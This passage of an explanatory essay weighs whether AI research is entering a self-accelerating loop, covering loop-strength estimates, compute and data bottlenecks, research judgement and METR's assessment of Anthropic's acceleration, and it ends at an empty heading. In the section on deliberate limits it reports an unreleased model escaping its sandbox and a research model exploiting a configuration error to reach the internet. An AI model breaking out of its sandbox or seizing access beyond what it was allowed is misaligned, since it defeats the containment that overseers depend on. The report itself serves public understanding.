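Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time for one trip around the loop rapidly approaches zero. In the worked example with r at 1.2, each doubling would have to take less than a day after about seventy doublings. The paper also describes a kind of growth that earlier models neglected, which is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time. An r above 1 is therefore good evidence for acceleration, but poor evidence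 for an infinite explosion as long as training a new model takes weeks or months.

Acceleration can also end by itself. In one version of Burtsev's model, σ equals 2/(1 − x), where x is the fraction of the distance to the current approach's limit that research has covered. If χa stays at 4, R starts at 2 and falls to 1 when x reaches one half. After that, each gain leads to a smaller one, even though research has covered only half the distance to the limit. A new approach to AI could move the limit further away and restart the acceleration.

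Burtsev also shows that several laboratories together can cross a threshold that none crosses alone. Suppose that in each of two laboratories, a gain produces 0.7 of a further gain in that laboratory and 0.4 in the other, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. If the delays are negligible, the combined reproduction number is 1.1. Estimates from one company's data could therefore miss an acceleration across the whole field. But Burtsev doesn't estimate this number for any real laboratory, and his numerical scenarios only show what follows from different assumptions.

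### How strong the loop is now

The estimates of r assume that AI already does all the research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked how close the loop is to sustaining itself while people still do much of the work. They use elasticities: the elasticity of one quantity with respect to another is the percentage by which it changes when the other rises by one per cent. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three factors is greater than 1:

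returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

A one per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by some amount, which raises research effort, which in turn raises efficiency. If the resulting gain is larger than the original one, progress speeds up even without growth in outside inputs. The Jones model with AI labour is a special case that assumes one per cent more efficiency always brings one per cent more research labour. The effects of efficiency on capability and of capability on research effort then multiply to 1, leaving only r.

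Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. They estimate the factors as follows:

- Returns to research: about 1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and so have the research inputs. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.
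- Response of capability to efficiency: about 6.5. This is the number of ECI points a model gains when its training compute rises by a factor of e, about 2.72. A doubling adds about 4.5 points. The authors assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency works like an equal gain in compute.
- Response of research effort to capability: unknown. They therefore calculate how large it would have to be.

If the returns to research are 1, the missing response must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, and 4.5 increases of 15 per cent compound to roughly a doubling of research effort, the amount needed to produce the next doubling equally fast. For example, Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the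 condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with experience, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its programming tool Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

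Multiplying 0.087 (the 9 per cent before rounding) by 6.5 gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. It would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain its own acceleration. The authors believe that even 0.56 is too high. People tend to overrate how much AI helps them, and a fourfold gain in an engineer's work produces a less than fourfold gain in research, because research also depends on compute for experiments. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be about 2 to 4 per cent a point.

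The threshold is uncertain too. The higher of the two estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the whole process of building a model has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs still only triple, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls from the 9 per cent they calculate to about 7 per cent. But research inputs have probably begun to grow faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in inputs lowers the returns to research and raises the threshold again. The comparison of 9 with 15 per cent is a reasonable first estimate, but one plausible change to the figures behind it would reverse the result.

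The authors also think the response of research to capability is rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because GPT-1 and GPT-2 were too weak to do useful research. An average over 16 points can hide such a rise. If productivity doubled over the first twelve points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9 per cent a point, but the last four points would each have added about 17 to 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Nobody has published measurements that could show whether anything like this has happened.

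A loop below the threshold would still speed up progress, but the growth rate would eventually stop rising. In the same model, if research inputs from outside keep growing at their old rate, a loop of strength 0.56 would eventually make algorithmic efficiency grow 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as it would without the loop. Growth in training compute would add to this.

Revenue can create another feedback loop, in which more capable AI earns a company money to buy more chips, and those chips make its AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues extend their core condition to include such loops, but leave them out of their calculation because they expect them to be slower. The 15 per cent threshold therefore applies to AI research on a fixed stock of computers. If revenue is growing, acceleration could begin at a response below 15 per cent.

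### Why Naam's estimate is lower

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, was much more sceptical. In September 2026 he estimated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the terms of Cunningham and colleagues, that is a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2. A loop that weak would eventually speed up progress by only about 11 to 25 per cent, if outside inputs kept growing at their old rate.

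In both estimates, the loop is currently too weak to keep accelerating, and much of the difference between them can come from what counts as extra research effort. The 9 per cent figure comes from treating the surveyed fourfold gain as if it applied to all research. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the response without surveys. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI models by a measure of how far a more capable model can replace a larger number of copies. Older studies put that measure at about 0.15 to 0.3 per ECI point.

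No AI company has published the share of its research budget that it spends on running AI models. If the share were one-tenth, each ECI point would add only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, which is a tenth to a fifth of the threshold and the same range as Naam's. With these numbers, the share would have to be at least half to reach the threshold. The share is likely to rise as AI takes over more of the work, so this method can support both Naam's view of the present and the expectation that the loop will strengthen.

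Naam also relies on evidence that AI does less research by itself than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI measured how often its models completed real research tasks without human help. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, while Naam's extrapolation from benchmarks gives about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models. He acknowledges that the tasks differ. An AI that needs correcting every 15 minutes may also still save a researcher most of a day. In Burtsev's model, the loop can be strong even if people take part in every step, as long as they check and use the results efficiently.

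A deeper disagreement is about what would happen after full automation. Davidson and Houlden think acceleration would then be somewhat more likely than not. Naam expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive but doubts that it would keep accelerating without a major conceptual breakthrough, since AIs doing the research would face the same diminishing returns. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam adds that running more copies of a model helps solve many problems faster but soon stops helping with harder ones. In the Jones model, that amounts to a very low λ, which could keep r below 1 even if β is small.

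AI that improves AI could keep accelerating despite diminishing returns. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an essay on the blog *Noahpinion*, describes a model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That means β is above zero, as it is in every example in the table of doublings, including the one that accelerates. In the model, an explosion is impossible only if β is at least as large as λ.

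Fast progress doesn't show which side of the threshold the loop is on either. *Iron Makes Iron*, another essay, quotes METR's finding that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. A company can double its pace with more compute or with a loop well below the threshold, and a loop just above it may at first produce no visible acceleration. Burtsev therefore recommends measuring, over several generations of models, how much each gain in capability adds to research productivity and how much harder the next gain becomes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomised trials in which researchers work with models of different capability, to measure directly whether another ECI point is worth 2, 9 or 15 per cent.

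## What could slow or stop the loop?

The simplest form of the growth model treats research as a single kind of effort, which AI can supply in any quantity. AI research also takes computer time for experiments, months of training, data, and someone who can judge what is worth trying. If any of these stays scarce, further gains in AI capability add less and less to research, and a loop that began above the threshold for acceleration can fall below it.

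### Compute for experiments

Researchers test their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and 10 per cent to the final training of released models. If AI takes over the thinking while the stock of chips stays fixed, more researchers will share the same chips, and the AI researchers will also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments.

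Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. In a standard formula, the pace of research is

(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is research compute, L is research labour, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ). Suppose K and L both equal 1 today, and only L grows. The pace then rises by these factors:

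| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 500 | no ceiling |

Any elasticity below 1 caps the pace, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are. Progress under that cap slows as ideas get harder to find.

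Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires the familiar condition that λ exceeds β. If it is exactly 1, λ multiplied by the weight of labour must exceed β. If it is below 1, β must be negative, which means ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

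Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became far cheaper relative to wages. A company that can replace labour with compute should respond by using much more compute per employee, and these companies did. The 27 yearly observations gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means the two inputs are strong substitutes.

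Their second specification uses the number of experiments instead of raw compute, and assumes that a useful experiment must be nearly as large as the biggest current models. Those models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each operation got cheaper. The elasticity was estimated at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

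Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates still hold. But a constant ratio also means that the number of large experiments a company can run never changes in the data, so one of the two inputs in the second specification doesn't vary. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. A value below 1 implies complements, but 0.89 is too close to 1 to be conclusive.

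### Why compute may not block the loop

A few months earlier, Tom Davidson had argued in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a shortage of compute would probably not slow an explosion until late in its course. He was answering Epoch AI, which had pointed to an elasticity of about 0.7 in American manufacturing. Applied to AI research, that figure limits progress to about six times today's pace.

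Davidson thinks any ceiling below ten is implausible. An unlimited supply of first-rate researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and choose better ideas to test. Manufacturing offers few savings of that kind. The economic studies also cover only about a twofold range in the ratio of labour to capital, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Industries tend to find ways around a shortage if they have years to reorganise, and Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks.

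He also points out that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This doesn't help if every useful experiment has to be near the size of the largest models, since those grow as well. Davidson replies that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the world's total compute. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow.

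That is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck. It is weaker evidence about research on a fixed stock of chips, because total compute grew enormously over the same decade. Gundlach and colleagues also traced most of the efficiency gain to designs whose benefit grows with compute.

Davidson guesses that the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1. He thinks this is harmless in the early stages, but according to the table, with a thousand times the labour, an elasticity of 0.83 would give only a third of the research pace that an elasticity of 1 would. The ceiling also depends on the formula's equal weights for labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about one-third of the cost of developing models. If compute therefore has a weight of two-thirds, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.83 falls from 32 to less than 8.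 If companies have instead bought so much compute that good researchers are now the scarcer input, the ceiling is higher than in the table. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software improvements alone could be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

Training compute can impose a separate limit. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. With T fixed at 100, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 100, and after that they add nothing without more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit ever larger machines because they expected to have such machines. If the stock of chips were fixed, they would have a reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

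### The length of training runs

Training the largest models takes months, which delays every cycle of the loop. If every generation needs a two-month run, a company can train at most six generations a year. Progress could still accelerate, but only if each generation brought a larger improvement than the one before.

Eth and Davidson expect developers to shorten training runs. In their example, algorithms become 30 times as efficient while a run takes two months. The developer can use a factor of three to cut the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. Measured in doublings, shortening the run uses about a third of the efficiency gain. This would often be worthwhile, because in a period of very fast progress a model that took two months to train would soon be out of date. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts, don't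 need a long run. Training time therefore probably delays an explosion rather than preventing it, although nobody knows how far improvements made after training can go before someone has to train a new model from scratch.

### Data and results that are hard to check

A shortage of data could slow the loop, because more compute does not help training if models have nothing to learn from. Some researchers think data has driven much of what looks like progress in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Ho and colleagues argue instead that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data, in which case data should not run short.

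Some gains from data come only once. After a developer has removed the worst text from a training set, further filtering gains little. Data for the later stages of training can grow further, especially exercises in which a model attempts a task and receives a score. AI can help produce many of these exercises if a program can check the result, for example by running code against tests.

Many results in AI research are harder to check. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the language model Tülu 3, stresses this in the 2025 Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress*. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, learned in an environment that contained only the game, and the rules determined who won. There is no such score for how good a language model is. Lambert's team found that a small set of artificial examples about following instructions also improved Tülu 3's mathematics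 and reasoning. He calls this a lucky discovery and doubts that a system built to raise one narrow measure would have made it.

The record so far fits part of his argument. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. The researchers expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little computation, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where a proper test may need a large training run.

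In a reply to Lambert's essay, a reader who considers a rapid explosion likely suggests ways to train AI on the harder work. Developers could reward a model when its idea improves a small test model, or train it to predict the results of training runs. Skills learned on small cases might then carry over to large ones. But they would have to work on much larger cases, and the 2020 rule for dividing compute between network size and training text failed to do that.

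### Research judgement

Lambert's essay was a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In the scenario, AI that writes code extremely well develops into AI that does research, and progress accelerates from twice its normal rate to as much as a hundred times within a few years. Lambert thinks the scenario is wrong about what holds research back. Writing code faster and using chips more efficiently are useful, but researchers also spend their time looking through data, building intuition and committing to large training runs on a hunch. In his view, skill at coding problems does not lead anyone to attempt something like GPT-3.

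The reader who wrote the reply accepts much of this. In *AI 2027*, automating all the programming speeds up research only about fivefold, and the reader expects closer to threefold. A 25-fold speed-up requires AI that is better than people at all of AI research, including the messy work with data. The scenario assumes that getting from the first stage to the second would take about five years of ordinary human research, though AI help would shorten that. The reader suggests three to ten years, noting that the field took about ten to get from AlexNet to GPT-4, with the help of fast-growing compute.

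Lambert answered that he doesn't accept the fivefold starting point and expects further increases in research speed to come from compute rather than ability. The two agree that AI will become excellent at tasks with clear scores, but disagree about whether that progress also produces scientific judgement.

Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's own comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. This makes it hard to argue that research judgement is out of AI's reach. But choosing well between possible next steps is easier than deciding to stake most of a company's compute on an untried approach.

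*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) helps explain why the gap in judgement matters. It models research as many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Greater efficiency gives more AI labour for the same compute, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that still need a person. Suppose a tenth of the time in every project goes to steps that only people can do. Even if AI did everything else instantly, projects would finish only ten times as fast. Running more copies of the AI wouldn't raise that limit, but a more capable AI that took over half of the remaining human work would double it. The paper's model leaves out shortages of compute, so its results concern only how far AI can replace human thinking.

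Lambert also argues that if a little more compute for research brought extremely rapid progress, companies would put research ahead of serving customers. He expected research's share of compute to shrink, and he doubted that any company would give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of chips. One reply is that successful AI researchers would soon save more compute than they used, since the cost of running a model at a given level of performance already falls roughly 9- to 40-fold a year, depending on the task. How companies divide their chips is weak evidence either way, because they also serve customers to pay for the next generation of chips, which they would need even if research had very high returns.

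### When AI improves only part of the work

AI will probably help with some parts of model development much more than with others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a "growth spurt", an acceleration that stops by itself. Suppose that building a model takes two necessary processes with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and that their compute costs add up. Overall efficiency A is then given by

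1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If two processes each use one unit of compute and AI makes the second ten times as efficient, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1, and overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. A hundredfold improvement in the second process raises that factor to only 1.98, and it can never exceed 2 because the first process still uses one unit.

At the start, a one per cent improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by half a per cent. After the tenfold improvement, a further one per cent adds only 0.09 per cent, and after the hundredfold improvement, 0.01 per cent. A loop that starts well above the threshold for acceleration would therefore soon drop below it, even if AI kept improving the second process at the same rate. Progress would speed up again only if AI began to improve the first process too.

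A forecaster who sees AI research accelerate for a year needs to know which parts of the work are improving. If finished models are rapidly getting faster but training methods have changed little, that would suggest a temporary spurt.

### Faster AI research without more useful AI

The loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from broad capabilities, which make AI useful in the rest of the economy. AI might become far better at optimising algorithms, and so at improving itself, without getting much better at running a laboratory or managing a building project.

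For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the combined elasticity of the loop in AI research must stay above 1 after subtracting the rate at which efficiency gains lose their effect on those capabilities. Suppose the combined elasticity is 1.2, where anything above 1 means AI research accelerates, and each one per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency reduces the effect of further gains on broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent. Subtracting 0.3 from 1.2 leaves 0.9, which is below 1. Each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, its own growth rate rises by about 15 per cent, but the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by about 7 per cent.

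Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, perhaps because broad abilities need data that nobody has collected. A narrow acceleration would probably extend beyond AI research to software, much of mathematics and other work that a computer can check. A narrow system could also find something more widely useful, such as a method that lets models learn new tasks from very few examples. A purely narrow acceleration would complete the third step of the five-step argument, in which tools improve their successors, but not the fourth, in which the gain spreads to other engineering.

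### Limits to efficiency

A given chip can do only so much, however good AI researchers become, so the returns to research must fall to zero at that limit. Some parts of the software are already close to it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels use half of what the chip can deliver, perfect ones would only double the speed. Other parts of the software have improved by factors of thousands, and no comparable calculation shows where they must stop improving.

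Eth and Davidson see no reason for the overall limit to lie just above human ability. People were the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible, and their abilities vary widely. The first AI able to do all AI research will also probably take far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up. Since a brain can learn so much with that little computation, much more efficient training must be physically possible.

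The comparison with the brain is a reason to expect a distant limit, but it doesn't show that AI researchers could find such methods or that the methods would work on present chips. Progress could also slow long before software reaches the limit. In Burtsev's example, each gain starts to produce a smaller one when research is only halfway to the limit.

### Deliberate limits

People can also slow the loop on purpose. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress depends on more compute, even small obstacles matter, because a company that must delay a product also has less money to spend on chips.

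In 2026 AI companies paused some of their own training. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused work on its leading models in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Also in August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

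OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents attack its defences, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This second pause lasted eleven days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

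These pauses show that a leading developer can stop training its best models at short notice, and may do so without a law requiring it. They were also short, and sacrificed less progress than a pause might later. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every four months, eleven days of progress amount to about a tenth of a doubling. If AI research sped up tenfold, the same eleven days would amount to almost a whole doubling, and a company would have much more to lose by stopping while competitors carried on.

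## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The claim that AI is speeding up AI research can mean that programmers write code faster, researchers get results sooner, or models improve faster than they used to. A large gain in coding can produce only a small gain in the models, as happened with AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It has language models propose many versions of a program, scores each version automatically, and bases the next round on the best ones. AlphaEvolve made a low-level program used to train Google's Gemini models run 23 per cent faster. Google said the search took days, where human experts would have needed weeks. But that program does only a small part of the work, so Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, that saving equals about three days of progress.

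### Faster coding

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of AI tools for programmers. According to the abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects on which they had worked for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. Before the trial they had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

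Those were the tools of early 2025. In August of that year METR (2026) began a second study with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers worked about 18 per cent faster with AI and the new ones about 4 per cent faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider these results unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the study probably lost many of the people who gain most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which changed who was willing to join, and METR could not measure time properly for developers who ran several AI agents at once.

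The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to the tools of late 2026. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times still matters, because much of the evidence from AI companies is their own staff's estimates.

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared code base) in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity better than quality.

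Kwa (2026) argues that the eightfold figure still implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output. This estimate uses standard economic models and assumes that each line of code is as good as before and no wordier. Thomas Kwa works at METR, but the argument is his own and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

The gain depends on how much code matters to research. Suppose that output depends on code and on all other work, with weights that add up to one, and that only the amount of code changes. If code has a weight of one-half, eight times as much code raises output 2.8-fold. A weight of one-third raises it 2-fold, and a weight of one-fifth raises it 1.5-fold. The gain also depends on how useful the added code is. Claude may write longer programs than a person would, or small conveniences that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. If code is on average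 half as useful as before, the gain with a weight of one-third falls from 2-fold to about 1.6-fold.

Survey answers show a similar gap between speed and value. Technical workers told METR (2026) that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, while their median answer for speed was a factor of 3. They put the gain in value at a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR gives reasons to doubt that the gains are as large as people reported.

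### Research by AI agents

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. In September 2026, Anthropic put this share at 26 per cent for August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It used its own models to make the ratings. The index does not measure how much sooner the work gets done. Without Claude, people might have finished some of it quickly or never started it.

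OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September in *Research acceleration* (2026), saying it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported from OpenAI's data that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks had needed human intervention.

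OpenAI published more of this data in November, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses it to update Naam's comparison with benchmarks. The length of task on which OpenAI's models succeed 80 per cent of the time is only about 16 minutes, even after an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The corresponding figure from Google is about nine minutes. Extrapolations from benchmarks give roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, which is 41 times as long. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict.

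Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. Dividing the 33-fold gap by ten leaves a roughly threefold gap, which could reflect how much messier real tasks are. Naam is right that a long horizon on a benchmark doesn't mean an AI company can leave its models to work unsupervised for a day.

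AI models can save researchers a lot of time even if they often fail. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its attempts at tasks that would take a researcher two hours, and each attempt takes the researcher ten minutes to set up and check. A finished task then takes two attempts on average, or 20 minutes of the researcher's time, which is a sixfold gain on this kind of work. The gain disappears if the researcher can't quickly tell a good result from a bad one.

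Kirgis and colleagues tested that harder kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the papers they produced. Repeating one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that agents in mid-2026 could do the engineering for a research project but not produce research that specialists would accept.

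### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of this shows whether the models themselves are improving faster. To find this out, and to learn how much of any acceleration came from AI, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They published their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

According to METR's account, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, spending on running AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

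METR found that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and the result is easy to check, had probably doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Scores now rise by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

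Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 when it released a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026.

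The date at which the line bends can matter much more. Anthropic had made a similar calculation for Claude Mythos Preview, months before METR's assessment. hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of that analysis, gives the results for three possible dates, each marked by the release of a model:

| Model at which the line bends | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
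|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope hardly changes. The ratio of 4.28 comes from a line fitted to very few models over a short period, so it mostly reflects Mythos Preview's high score. METR's estimate includes more models after the bend, so it is less affected by this problem.

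The data may contain a jump as well as a steeper slope. Mythos is a family of models larger than any Anthropic had released before, and a larger model can raise the score once without changing the pace afterwards. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of informal posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the scores quite well. METR argues against a jump alone, but dprkay's version also includes a steeper slope. dprkay also notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share their dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. If they are variants of those public models, as dprkay assumes, they add little independent evidence.

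A process that feeds on itself should also produce a trend that keeps getting steeper, which one bend between two straight lines can't show. To test whether AI capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI fits seven kinds of trend to the same data, including a straight line, a line with a bend, and several curves that steepen continuously. With only a year of scores after October 2025, a bend would be hard to tell from a gentle curve.

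METR says it may also be overestimating the acceleration because the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may be underestimating the acceleration if automating more research tasks is already speeding up progress again.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this number very uncertain. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, the simplest reading is that AI contributes 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and that without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one.

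Part of the argument is by elimination. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarises METR's view that a wave of hiring, a new supply of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR itself says that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that most of the acceleration by October 2026 was probably due to AI. It found the interviews and staff surveys consistent with a doubling caused by AI, though hard to interpret.

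But a single change in method can produce a lasting acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, that the best ECI score across all developers began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and that the faster pace then stayed roughly constant. Nobody attributed it to AI agents, which were still too weak to help much. Most of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept to their old trend until late 2025 and then began improving faster by a similar factor, so the pace across the whole field has not doubled a second time. Nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic benefited later than OpenAI from the same change, the large-scale training of models to reason step by step.

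This objection is serious because OpenAI's faster progress also lasted. But METR saw how algorithmic efficiency changed in each part of Anthropic's training process, so it could have noticed whether the gains came mainly from reasoning. The public can't check this because Anthropic removed the relevant evidence.

Naam also thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading developers. He cites Garicano and Imas, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This may conflict with METR's finding less than it seems to, because METR's public statement rules out only faster growth in training compute, and companies also spend money on experiments and on running AI agents. An economist may count the agents as a research expense, while METR counts their work as help from AI.

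### What Anthropic removed

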